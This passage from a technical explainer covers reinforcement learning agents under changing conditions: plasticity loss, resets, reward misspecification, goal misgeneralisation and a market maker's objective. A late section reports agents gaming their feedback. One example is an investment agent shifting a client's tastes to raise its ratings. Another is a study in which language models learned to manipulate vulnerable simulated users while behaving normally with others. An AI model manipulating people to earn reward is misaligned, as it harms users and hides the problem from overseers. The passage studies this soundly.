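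| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games they played. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. To compare such drops, Blüml and colleagues subtract a random agent's score in each version. After this adjustment, people's scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell by about 37 percent and PPO's fell by 98 percent.

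An agent that relies on a missing cue can do worse than one that acts at random. In River Raid, the five algorithms tested scored between 234 and 721 after the colours were changed, while random play scored about 1,476.

IMPALA held up best of the six. Its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, but on average it still did better in the changed games than expert human players do in the originals. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its methods of collecting data and updating its policy may help. IMPALA also uses a more complex network than the others, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

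Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen also did better. One type, SCoBots, chooses its actions with a decision tree based on the objects' properties. It lost about 20 percent overall, the smallest drop of any agent. Colour changes hardly affected these object-based agents, but most gameplay changes did. Someone also has to adapt the method to each domain by specifying what counts as an object.

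### What a frozen agent can show about adaptation

The experiment cannot fully support the claim in the paper's title. People could learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents could not. People also played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A fairer test of adaptation would let the agents continue training and count how many frames they needed to recover.

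People also started from a low level. In the changed version of Pong, they lost by 12 points on average (95 percent confidence interval −17 to −6), and PPO's score of −15 falls within that interval. Their advantage in that game is mainly that the change did not lower their scores.

In some games, the change removed a source of reward as well as a cue. In Kangaroo, players earn points by punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching a lost child. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents prioritized fighting over the rescue. Without enemies, a policy built around fighting earns nothing, even if the agent reads the screen perfectly, so the failure is closer to one caused by a badly chosen reward than to one caused by a misleading cue.

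The Pong result still matters to anyone who trains an agent and then freezes it, because a high score in the training environment doesn't show what the policy depends on. A trading agent might appear to have learned how a share behaves when it has learned to follow an index that usually moves with the share. Its operator can check for this with the method used on Pong, by holding one input constant, or changing it in a way that shouldn't matter, and seeing whether the agent's actions change.

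### Loss of plasticity and how to measure it

Training on the changed game might teach the Pong agent to follow the ball, but only if its network could still learn. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) say that a network has lost plasticity if training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve that of a freshly initialised network, whose weights still have their random starting values.

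*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that a network can lose: fitting new training data and doing well on new examples outside that data. A trader needs both, because a network that has only memorised the last three months of prices won't help with tomorrow's trades.

Reinforcement learners can lose plasticity even when their environment is stationary. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that an agent's data change whenever its policy changes, because it visits different states. Its targets also keep changing, as they do in Q-learning, so the network has to keep adjusting to both.

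An operator can test for lost plasticity by training the old network and a fresh one on the same recent data, then comparing them on data that neither has seen. If the fresh network does clearly better, the old one has probably lost plasticity. If the old network does just as well, it probably failed earlier because its weights were frozen. In markets, however, there may be too little recent data for a fresh network to learn much, so the old network may do better because of its earlier training, even if it has lost plasticity.

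Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity with a separate learning task that they can repeat throughout training. They take a copy of the network, add a random offset to each of its current outputs, and train the copy to produce these new values for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is

(loss before training − loss after training) / loss before training.

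Each offset is the sine of a random angle, so the initial loss is always about 0.5 per output. If training reduces the loss to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. An earlier version of the test, from Lyle and colleagues (2023), used targets that did not follow the shape of the network's current outputs, so the initial loss could change as the network learned. A nearly constant initial loss makes measurements from different stages of training easier to compare.

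### Suspected causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why a network might become hard to change, and three of them are easy to see in small examples.

The first possible cause is that units become inactive. For example, a rectified linear unit might compute 2x − 1 for inputs x between 0 and 1, and output zero whenever the result is negative. It is active when x is above 0.5. If one large update lowers the constant from −1 to −3, the result is negative for every possible input, so the unit always outputs zero. A small change in its weights would not change the output, so the gradient is zero and training stops updating them. The unit can recover only if earlier layers start sending it different inputs. As more units become inactive, the network has fewer it can use to learn.

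Weights also tend to grow during training. If each step moves a weight by about 0.001, 100 steps can double a weight of 0.1 but change a weight of 10 by only 1 percent. A network with large weights may therefore need far more training to change what it computes.

The third suspect is the shape of the loss surface, the landscape formed by the loss as the weights vary. Suppose that two weights are at distances x and y from their best values and the loss is

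½(ax² + by²),

where a and b measure how steeply the surface curves in each direction. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2/a, so the steepest direction limits the speed in every other direction. With a at 100, b at 1 and a step size of 1/a, it takes about 69 steps to halve the error in y. If a rises to 10,000, it takes about 6,900. And if b falls to zero, y has no effect on the loss and training can't adjust it at all.

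None of these explanations holds in every case. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Lyle and colleagues constructed counterexamples for each proposed sign of plasticity loss, in which the sign's correlation with plasticity loss disappeared or reversed. A network with many inactive units may be losing plasticity, but an operator can't tell from that count alone.

### Gradual and abrupt change

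Liu and Mou point out that most tests of plasticity change the task abruptly. In one common test, a network learns a random label for each picture in a set, and then every picture gets a new random label. They compared abrupt and gradual versions of four tests, two using pictures, with either new labels or rearranged pixels, and two using text.

For the picture labels, they moved a number α from 0 to 1 in small steps. In the first half of the transition, the target was

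(1 − 2α) × old label + 2α × uniform,

where "uniform" gives every label the same probability. In the second half, the uniform part shrank and the new label took its place. With ten possible labels and α at 0.25, the old label has a probability of 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05. When α reaches 0.5, all ten have a probability of 0.1. Liu and Mou also describe a more general method, which trains on a mixture of old and new examples and gradually raises the share of new ones.

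Researchers found that networks kept their plasticity much longer when the task changed gradually. They explain this in terms of valleys in the loss surface. Suppose a weight sits at 3, the bottom of a valley that spans 2 to 4. If the bottom moves to 3.2, the weight is still in the same valley, and gradient descent takes it to the new bottom. If the bottom jumps to 8, the weight may end up in another, shallower valley and stay there.

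Liu and Mou prove a version of this for small changes that stretch or rotate the loss surface. These changes move each valley without making it shallower, so the network remains as good at the new task as it was at the old one. A real change could make the valley shallower, and a network that followed the valley would gradually get worse.

Their tests used labelled examples, not agents that act, so they are only indirect evidence about trading. Still, the result complements the theory of change-point tests. Small changes are hard to detect, but a network that keeps training may be able to follow them without detecting them.

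Liu and Mou suggest that mixing old and new data can also protect a network when the environment itself changes abruptly. However, the network then adapts more slowly. In the toy market, for instance, an equal mixture of days from before and after a flip would make holding look no better than cash in either state.

### The slippery ant

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* in *Nature* in 2024. Its main finding, as summarised by Maheshwari and colleagues, is that networks that learn one task after another become worse at learning with each additional task. The Slippery Ant, an experiment from this line of work, has become a standard test for reinforcement learners. A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction between its feet and the ground changes every two million steps to a random value between 0.02 and 2.

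Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe the main results and repeat the experiment in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. With ordinary PPO, the robot's performance eventually collapsed. Changing the settings of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, only delayed the collapse. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) prevented it. In the original study, the best results came from combining that penalty with continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random values to a small share of the weights that contribute least to the network's output.

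The Adam settings matter because Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size. Under common settings, the size estimate covers a much longer period than the gradient average. If gradients suddenly become ten times larger, Adam's steps are nearly five times their normal size ten updates later. When both cover the same period, as in the adjusted version, the steps don't grow. This protects the network from some damaging updates but doesn't address why the gradients grew.

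### Exploration noise

Grieco and colleagues trace the growth in gradients to exploration. In tasks like these, PPO's network chooses an average action μ, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Training tends to reduce σ as the agent becomes better at its task. For an action a, the logarithm of its probability density is

−(a − μ)² / (2σ²) − log σ + constant.

The slope of this expression with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical action differs from μ by about σ, so the slope is typically about 1/σ. The curvature has magnitude 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger and the curvature 100 times larger, so the largest stable step size is 100 times smaller.

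The researchers proved similar bounds for PPO's full loss, under some technical assumptions. They then trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, resetting σ to its initial value every 500 iterations. As σ shrank again after each reset, gradients grew slightly faster than 1/σ and curvature grew roughly as 1/σ², close to what the theory predicts.

The researchers also repeated the Slippery Ant experiment with 100 training runs per method. Performance collapsed when σ did, and the methods that prevented the collapse also kept σ higher. Ordinary PPO performed about as well as the L2-regularised agent when it had to follow the σ values recorded with L2 regularisation, but without the weight penalty. When the researchers tested the final policies without action noise, the agent that also used continual backpropagation scored about 20 percent lower than the other two. This reverses the original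 ranking, which came from tests with noise.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that the standard deviation alone can explain why these remedies work. Their evidence supports this for PPO in this environment, but other algorithms explore differently, and some networks, such as those in Liu and Mou's tests, lose plasticity without exploring at all.

Another of their results shows that stable training is not enough for good performance. They let σ shrink as usual but reduced the step size in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the robot's reward levelled off at slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. One likely reason is that an agent with a small σ tries almost nothing new. Like the agent in the shortcut maze, it may fail to adapt because it has no data about better actions.

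An experiment with a robot arm supports this idea. After the arm had learned to reach targets, the researchers locked its base joint and continued training. They reset σ to 1 for one group of agents at the start of this phase, and gave others bonuses of different sizes (including zero) for acting more randomly. The agents with the reset σ adapted much better across 30 simulated runs. On a real arm with 50 targets, the policy trained with a reset scored 0.045 on average, compared with −0.009 for the best of the others. The researchers tested only one policy per method on the real arm, so the simulated runs are better evidence that resetting σ works reliably.

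Resetting σ alone let the agent learn the new task, so the rest of its network was still usable. Operators who see an agent stop adapting should therefore check how much it still explores before they replace its network. More exploration still has its usual drawbacks, and in a market each extra random action could be a losing trade.

### Resets and normalisation under noise

Noise can make plasticity loss worse even if the environment never changes. Bordne and Biedenkapp studied this with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others, called critics, to estimate their value. SAC trains on random samples of past steps, which it stores in a replay buffer. The tasks were to make a simulated humanoid walk, a four-legged robot run and a simpler two-legged walker run. They added random noise to either the agent's observations or its actions, and trained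 five agents per setting for a million steps.

They tested two remedies, separately and together. A full reset gives all the networks new random weights every 200,000 steps but keeps the replay buffer, so the new networks can relearn from old experience. Layer normalisation rescales the totals within a layer to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Totals of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do totals of 200, 400 and 600. Growing weights therefore can't push all the units in a layer below zero at once.

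Both remedies improved results on the humanoid and the four-legged robot but not on the walker. Averaged over the three tasks, resets helped more as the observations became noisier. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at all three levels of observation noise. Resets still helped when the actions were noisy, but their advantage did not grow with the noise.

The plasticity measurements only partly explain these results. In most of the four-legged robots that failed to learn, the critics had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise made this outcome more common. On the walker task, however, noise left networks more plastic on average, and the more plastic ones did slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspect that noise kept the networks from settling too early on simple behaviour. With the humanoid, some agents failed despite losing little plasticity. These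 are also correlations, so they don't establish how far plasticity loss caused the failures or resulted from them.

In the worst case, the critics' estimates diverged. A critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next state, and a network's shared weights can turn this into a feedback loop. Suppose one weight w gives the current state a value of w and the next state a value of 2w. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the prediction error is 1.98w − w = 0.98w. Each update raises the current state's estimate toward its target, but raises the target by almost twice as much. With a step size of 0.1, 100 updates on only this transition multiply w by more than 11,000. A table avoids this loop because it stores the two values separately.

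Noise made such divergence more likely, and ordinary SAC never recovered from it on the four-legged robot at the highest level of observation noise. Layer normalisation mainly prevented the divergence but still allowed some loss of plasticity. Unlike a reset, it lets the agent keep everything it has learned, so it may be the better choice when a temporary loss of skill would be harmful.

### The drop after a reset

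After a full reset, the agent has to act with an untrained network. In a simulation it only loses some reward, but a trading agent would place nearly random orders with real money until it had relearned enough from its replay buffer.

Maheshwari and colleagues designed AltNet to avoid this. It keeps two networks that share one replay buffer. The active network acts and learns, while the passive one only learns. At fixed intervals, the passive network takes over and the previously active one is reset, which gives it time to train before it acts again.

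They compared AltNet with ordinary SAC, standard resets, and an older method that resets one member of a group of networks at a time and uses the whole group to choose actions. They ran each method ten times on four simulated control tasks. The table gives the area under the learning curve, which is larger when scores are high and steady.

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
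| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Standard resets | 467 | 565 |
| Group of networks with voting | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

Standard resets helped much more when the agent made four updates per step than when it made one. With one update per step, they did worse than no resets in two of the four tasks. A network that trains less on each piece of data takes longer to recover from a reset. AltNet avoided the sharp drops at both settings.

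AltNet has to train two networks, but its results were nearly the same when the two together had no more weights than a single SAC network. Continual backpropagation is another compromise. It replaces only a small part of the network at a time, so the agent keeps most of what it has learned. But it needs a reliable way to tell which parts the agent can do without, and the Slippery Ant results suggest it doesn't always improve the final policy.

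AltNet's main tests used environments that stayed the same, where old experience remains useful. After a regime change, a fresh network trained on a replay buffer can learn the wrong policy. Suppose an agent in the toy market stores the last 1,000 days and the market flipped 100 days ago. In its buffer, the price repeats its last move about 58 percent of the time, so holding after a rise appears to earn 0.16 a day when it now loses 0.2. A reset network would relearn the old policy, so the operator would also have to discard the older data, leaving the network only 100 days to learn from.

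## When the reward stops measuring the goal

A network that can still learn, trained on recent data, will learn whatever behavior is rewarded. If the reward leaves out a cost, like the holding charge in the first section, an agent with a larger step size or a fresh network will just relearn the same losing policy, and a change-point test on its rewards will detect no change.

### How a faulty reward can pass every test

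Designers rarely have a number for what they really want, so they choose things they can measure and weight them. A common form is

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a feature, a measured property of what happened, such as profit or time taken, and each w is its weight.

Training leaves some of these weights untested. If a feature is zero in every training situation, as the holding charge was, the agent behaves the same whatever its weight. If two features are always equal, only the sum of their weights matters, so weights of 1 and 0 produce the same behaviour as 0 and 1. In either case, more testing under the same conditions won't reveal a wrong weight.

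For example, a trading agent's reward might value its shares at the mid-price, halfway between the best prices at which others offer to buy and to sell. This is accurate enough while the mid-price stays close to the best buyer's offer. In a busy market, the mid-price might be 100 and the best buyer might offer 99.99, so the reward overvalues 1,000 shares by only 10. If the best buyer offers 97 in a panic and the mid-price is still 100, the reward overvalues them by 3,000.

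### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat the reward its designer gives it as evidence about the goal rather than as its definition. The agent should also take into account the environment the designer had in mind.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that optimises her reward as written may later drive through lava. But a robot that takes into account what its training maps contained can infer that a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the engineer may well have wanted one.

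The probability that w is the true set of weights, given the weights w̃ that the designer wrote and the training environment M̃, is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the reward, and φ̃ holds the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

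An agent can't step on lava on a map without lava, whatever its reward, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely before training, they are still equally likely afterwards.

This knowledge protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point from the reward, and the robot can take a direct route of four steps, one of them on lava, or a six-step detour around it. The average lava weight is 0, so the direct route loses 4 points on average and looks better than the detour, which loses 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare worst cases, in which the direct route loses 14 points and the detour still loses 6.

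In a small grid-world experiment, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps included 5 percent lava. Robots that inferred the possible rewards and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another experiment, two sensors indicated the same terrain for every square in training, but lava later registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that registered as such on both sensors.

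The method also helped when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and it sometimes labelled lava as "target". A trading system that sorts every day into "calm" or "turbulent" before computing its reward could hide a new kind of market in the same way.

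Planning for the worst case has drawbacks too. The robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. The method also needs a reference point for judging plans. If staying in cash counts as zero under every candidate reward, a cautious trader will stay in cash unless a trade looks good under all of them. The researchers got the best results in their tests by comparing each plan with the average features seen in training, though they expect the best reference point to vary.

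The researchers drew some of the proxy rewards at random and set others themselves instead of collecting them from human designers, so we can't tell how well the formula describes people's mistakes. It also assumes that the agent's list of possible rewards contains something close to the true one. In the experiments, every possible reward was a weighted sum of features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the agent can put a prior on the possible rewards and approximately update it.

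A designer can also reduce the ambiguity by considering more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car's reward designed for clear weather. It proposes that designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and its method then combines these rewards into one. According to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), He and Dragan (2021) have the learner search for an unusual environment in which the current reward fails, so that a person can correct it. For a trading reward, that might mean computing it for a day when nobody is buying and asking the trader whether the number makes sense.

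### When the reward is right and the agent pursues something else

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing even when its reward measures the goal perfectly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

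This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. The Pong agent that relied on its opponent's paddle failed differently, because it stopped playing well.

An operator can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward by checking what reward the agent receives in the new situation. The CoinRun agent receives no reward when it misses the coin, so further training can correct it. When the reward omits the holding charge, the trading agent's reward stays high while its account shrinks, so further training does not help.

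Both faults can arise because two things always occur together in training. Reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the end of the level, much like the two sensors in the grid world. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels.

The idea of a misgeneralised goal is harder to apply to markets. Suppose an agent trained on years when small companies did best keeps buying them after they stop outperforming. It may have learned the goal of owning small companies, but outdated value estimates would explain its behaviour equally well. The idea is more useful when an agent competently pursues the same wrong outcome in many new situations.

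### The market maker's objective

Market making shows how a single number in a reward can become outdated. As it trades, a market maker ends up holding shares whose price may fall, or owing shares whose price may rise. In Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, the market maker maximises the expected value of

W_T + S_T I_T − (σ²/2) ∫₀ᵀ γₜ Iₜ² dt.

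The first two terms are the market maker's final wealth, which is its cash, W_T, plus the final share price, S_T, times its inventory, I_T. The last term is a penalty for risk, where σ is price volatility and γ is the market maker's risk aversion. The penalty uses squared inventory because, if the price of one share has a variance of σ² over some period, the value of I shares has a variance of σ²I².

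Suppose a share costs 100 and has a daily price volatility of 1 percent, so σ is 1. Let γ be 0.1, and suppose that each share of inventory the market maker is willing to carry brings in an extra 0.90 a day from trading. Its daily objective is then

0.9I − 0.05σ²I²,

which is highest at 9/σ², or nine shares.

If price volatility rises to 3 percent, the variance becomes nine times as large and the best inventory falls to one share. But if the designer fixed σ at 1, the penalty is one ninth of what it should be, and the agent still carries nine shares, as if γ had fallen from 0.1 to about 0.011. That position is worth 8.1 − 36.45 = −28.35 a day under the correct objective, but 8.1 − 4.05 = 4.05 under the agent's reward.

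The agent may get no sign of this from its rewards. To train it step by step, Chen and colleagues replace final wealth with a reward for each period:

earnings from the gap between prices − (γₜ/2) σ² I² Δ − transaction costs,

where Δ is the length of the period. The change in the share price does not appear. Under two conditions, it makes no difference on average: the expected price change is zero, and the market maker's trades in a period are independent of how the price moves in that period. This removes a lot of noise from the reward. It also means that if price volatility triples while customers keep trading as before, an agent with a fixed σ receives the same rewards as it did in the calm market.

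### Making price volatility an input

The natural fix is to replace the constant σ with current price volatility, σₜ. The penalty (γ/2)σₜ²I² is still a fixed function, and it is correct whether volatility is 1 percent or 3 percent. Chen and colleagues already treat time this way. Their formula stays the same, but its γₜ rises towards the end of the trading day, when the market maker has less time to sell what it holds. Although their agent observes a running estimate of price volatility, the σ in their objective has no time index.

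The best reply to the claim that fixed rewards cannot cope with change is that the designer has often fixed a value that should have been an input, or rewarded an action instead of its result. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) ask in *Active inference* whether an agent that controls a thermostat should earn a reward for turning on the heating only in winter. Rewarding the agent for keeping the room near 20 °C largely removes the problem.

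However, an input helps only if the agent can measure it in time. Chen and colleagues' running estimate is an exponential moving average of squared returns, with a step size of 0.05 in their simulations. If the true variance jumps from 1 to 9, the estimate reaches only about 5, on average, after 14 updates. That takes 14 minutes with their one-minute data but nearly three weeks with daily data. Even when price volatility is constant, the estimate is typically off by about 23 percent if returns are normally distributed, and by more if extreme returns are common. The market maker must therefore trade speed against noise in its reward as well as in its value estimates.

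The designer also has to know which inputs matter. Suppose the mid-price is 100 and the market maker buys at 99.95, which earns it a reward of 0.05 per share. If the sellers know more than it does, the price may fall by 0.08 on average as they sell, so the market maker really loses 0.03 per share. This effect, called adverse selection, breaks the condition that trades are independent of price moves, and no measure of price volatility corrects for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out adverse selection and competing market makers.

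After a failure, someone can nearly always name an input that would have prevented it, so the reply is hard to refute, but it does little to help the designer beforehand. A correct reward is also not enough if the agent has never trained in the conditions it covers. A frozen policy trained only at price volatility near 1 percent may hold too many shares at 3 percent, even though the penalty is correct.

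The goal can change too. If the market maker's owner loses capital elsewhere and wants to take less risk, γ should rise. γ could also be an input, but the owner would have to supply its new value because market data don't contain it.

### Does active inference avoid the problem?

Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, associated mainly with Karl Friston, that does without a separate reward. Its agents have a model of how hidden states of the world produce what they observe, and a probability distribution over the observations they prefer. For each possible sequence of actions, π, the agent calculates its expected free energy, which in simplified form is

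G(π) = −(expected information gained about hidden states) − (expected log-probability of the observations under its preferences).

It favours sequences with a low G, which lead to observations that are informative, preferred or both.

Sajid and colleagues claim that this avoids the difficulty of specifying a reward and suits environments that change. They compared five agents on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem. The agent starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid and has up to 15 steps to find a frisbee. The frisbee is on one of two known squares, and a hole is on the other. Reaching the frisbee scores 100, falling into the hole scores nothing, and either one ends the episode.

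Two agents used Q-learning. One took a random action 10 percent of the time throughout, and the other started with only random actions and gradually stopped taking them. A third agent used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which keeps probabilities for the possible rewards and transitions, and plans with samples from them. The other two used active inference, one with a strong preference for the frisbee over the hole and one with no preferences. Each agent played 200 runs of 500 episodes. In the changing version, the frisbee and the hole swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

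| Agent | Average score, no swaps | Average score, five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, declining exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The gap is large because Sajid and colleagues built both possible layouts into the active inference agent's model, so after one fall it could infer that the frisbee was on the other square. If the agent loses one episode after each swap and has an even chance of losing the first episode, its expected score is 494.5/500, or 98.9 percent, which matches the table.

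The Bayesian learner had no such variable for the layout. It kept counts of where it had found the reward, so it took longer to adapt after each successive swap, like the averaging learner in the section on step sizes.

Sajid and colleagues call the simulations "purely an illustration of the conceptual premises". They left out context-aware reinforcement learners, including Padakandla and colleagues' method, which keeps a separate table for each setting. They also acknowledge that a more elaborate Bayesian learner might do as well as their agent. A fair comparison would tell every agent about the two layouts. A Q-learner with one table per layout and a rule to switch tables after a fall could also recover in one episode.

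The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a reward stops measuring the goal. The frisbee moved, but finding it was still the aim, and the agent's preferences stayed the same. Every learner had to correct outdated beliefs about where to go.

Fixed preferences work much like a fixed reward. The active inference agent's preferences made the frisbee e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the hole, with log-probabilities of 4 and −4. If we treat these log-probabilities as rewards, minimising G means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for information. When Sajid and colleagues converted rewards of 100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole into preferences, the agents behaved nearly identically, with Bayesian reinforcement learning scoring 99.8 and active inference 99.5. A market maker whose preferences assumed a price volatility of 1 percent would have the same problem as one with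 an outdated penalty.

Active inference agents can also learn their preferences, but this may make matters worse. When Sajid and colleagues let agents learn to prefer whatever they observed most often, some that kept falling into the hole came to prefer it. In one version, the agent went straight to the hole after five trials. The researchers count this as success under the theory because the agent behaves consistently. But a trader wouldn't want an agent that learned to prefer losses because it lost money often.

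The information term is more useful because it gives the agent a reason to investigate what it is uncertain about, without a separate exploration rule. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) tested a version that also plans how future observations would improve its model. The agents had to find resources that moved with the seasons on a ten-by-ten grid. In early trials, the new agents survived 8.2 percent longer than an earlier active inference method and 35 percent longer than Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learners, which also account for their uncertainty about the environment when planning.

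This is a stronger comparison than FrozenLake, and it suggests that planning to learn can help when conditions change. But it gives no reason to think that preferences go out of date less easily than rewards, since Hodson and colleagues also describe the preferences in active inference as a fixed set. They report that active inference performed about as well as other algorithms in earlier benchmarks, and that it needs too much computation for most real applications.

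### Changing the reward, and agents that influence the change

If conditions or goals change in ways that no input captures, someone has to revise the reward. This works well if the revision depends only on what people want. But if the agent's actions can affect it, the agent may get more reward by influencing the revision than by serving its client.

Suppose an investment agent's reward is a client's monthly rating. The client initially rates a steady portfolio 2 and a risky one 1. The agent could spend a month sending exciting stories about big winners, which would earn a rating of 0 that month but change the client's tastes, so that the client would then rate a risky portfolio 5 and a steady one 1. Over a year, the steady portfolio earns 12 × 2 = 24, while sending the stories and then switching to the risky portfolio earns 0 + 11 × 5 = 55. An agent that maximises its total rating therefore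 sends the stories, even though 11 months of the risky portfolio are worth only 11 by the client's original standards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a general model of this problem, extending the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change over time and the agent's actions can affect it. The paper shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward an agent for changing what people want, in ways those people may not endorse.

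A shorter planning horizon is a partial remedy. An agent that looks only one month ahead expects a rating of 2 if it leaves the client's tastes alone and 0 if it sends stories, so it leaves them alone. But over two months the totals are 4 and 5, so an agent that looks that far ahead starts sending stories. A short horizon also prevents useful planning, such as when a market maker gradually reduces its inventory before the close.

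The agent could instead judge every outcome by the client's original ratings. This removes the incentive to send the stories, but it also counts the client's own changes of mind as losses. Suppose the client decides independently, after two months, that a riskier portfolio suits them better. The remaining ten months are then worth 10 instead of 20 by the original ratings, so the agent would give up as much as 10 in ratings to prevent the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an agent should aim for when preferences change, and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious.

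Agents have learned to exploit this kind of feedback in experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest, so an average over all users could hide the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it happens with real people.

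A trading agent can influence its own reward. A market maker that supplies most of the quotes in a thinly traded share can keep the mid-price still by leaving its quotes unchanged. This lowers measured volatility and therefore the penalty for holding inventory, but the risk of a sudden price jump remains.

A risk manager's revisions can have a similar effect. Suppose the manager halves γ after every quarter without a large loss. In the earlier example, the best inventory is inversely proportional to γ, so three such quarters raise it from nine shares to 72. The range trader's rule, which made small gains until the price slid, would do very well under this policy. Because strategies with rare, large losses keep γ low for longer, an agent trained over many quarters could learn to favour them.

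Designers can limit this by basing revisions on information the agent cannot affect. For example, the owner could set γ according to the capital they can afford to lose, and estimate price volatility from a related market where the agent does not trade. These measures may fit the agent's own market less closely. For a thinly traded share, there may be no good substitute, and someone would have to check whether the market maker's own quotes are keeping the price still.

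## Preparing an agent for changes before they come

The market maker that carries nine shares does well in a calm market and very badly in a turbulent one. If it adapts only after its losses or a change-point test reveal the turbulence, it loses money in the meantime. A designer can instead prepare the agent in advance. The designer can choose a policy that performs acceptably in every environment they fear, or train the agent in many environments so that it learns to recognise which one it is in. They can also store what the agent has learned in a form that is quick to update, or forecast the next environment from past trends. All of these methods require the designer to know something about the change before it happens.

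### Planning for the worst environment in a set

To find a robust policy, the designer first lists a set U of environments that might occur. The designer doesn't have to say how likely each one is. The robust policy is the one with the best worst-case result:

max over π of [ min over P in U of V^π_P(s₀) ],

where V^π_P(s₀) is the value of the starting state under policy π if the transition probabilities are P. Researchers call a decision process with such a set a robust Markov decision process. The payoffs can vary within the set too.

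In the previous section, the market maker's daily objective was 0.9I − 0.05σ²I², where I is its inventory and σ is price volatility in percent. Suppose σ may be 1 or 3, and the market maker must choose its inventory before it knows which.

| Inventory | Calm day (σ = 1) | Turbulent day (σ = 3) | Average if one day in ten is turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 share | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 5 shares | 3.25 | −6.75 | 2.25 |
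| 9 shares | 4.05 | −28.35 | 0.81 |

The robust choice is to hold one share, because its worst result, 0.45, is the highest that any inventory can guarantee. If turbulence never arrives, holding one share instead of nine costs 3.20 a day, or 800 over a year of 250 trading days. On a turbulent day, holding nine shares instead of one costs 28.80, as much as holding one share costs over nine calm days. The two choices therefore do equally well on average if one day in ten is turbulent.

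At that frequency, though, five shares do much better than either. A trader with a decent estimate of how often turbulence occurs should usually maximise the average. The max-min policy makes more sense when the trader has no such estimate, or when one very bad day would put them out of business.

The result also depends heavily on which days the designer includes in the set. Adding a day with σ at 10 cuts the robust inventory to 0.09 shares, and the market maker has practically left the market. If the designer keeps the original set and σ rises to 5, a value that set left out, holding one share loses 0.35 a day. That is far less than the 93.15 lost by holding nine shares, but the guarantee no longer applies.

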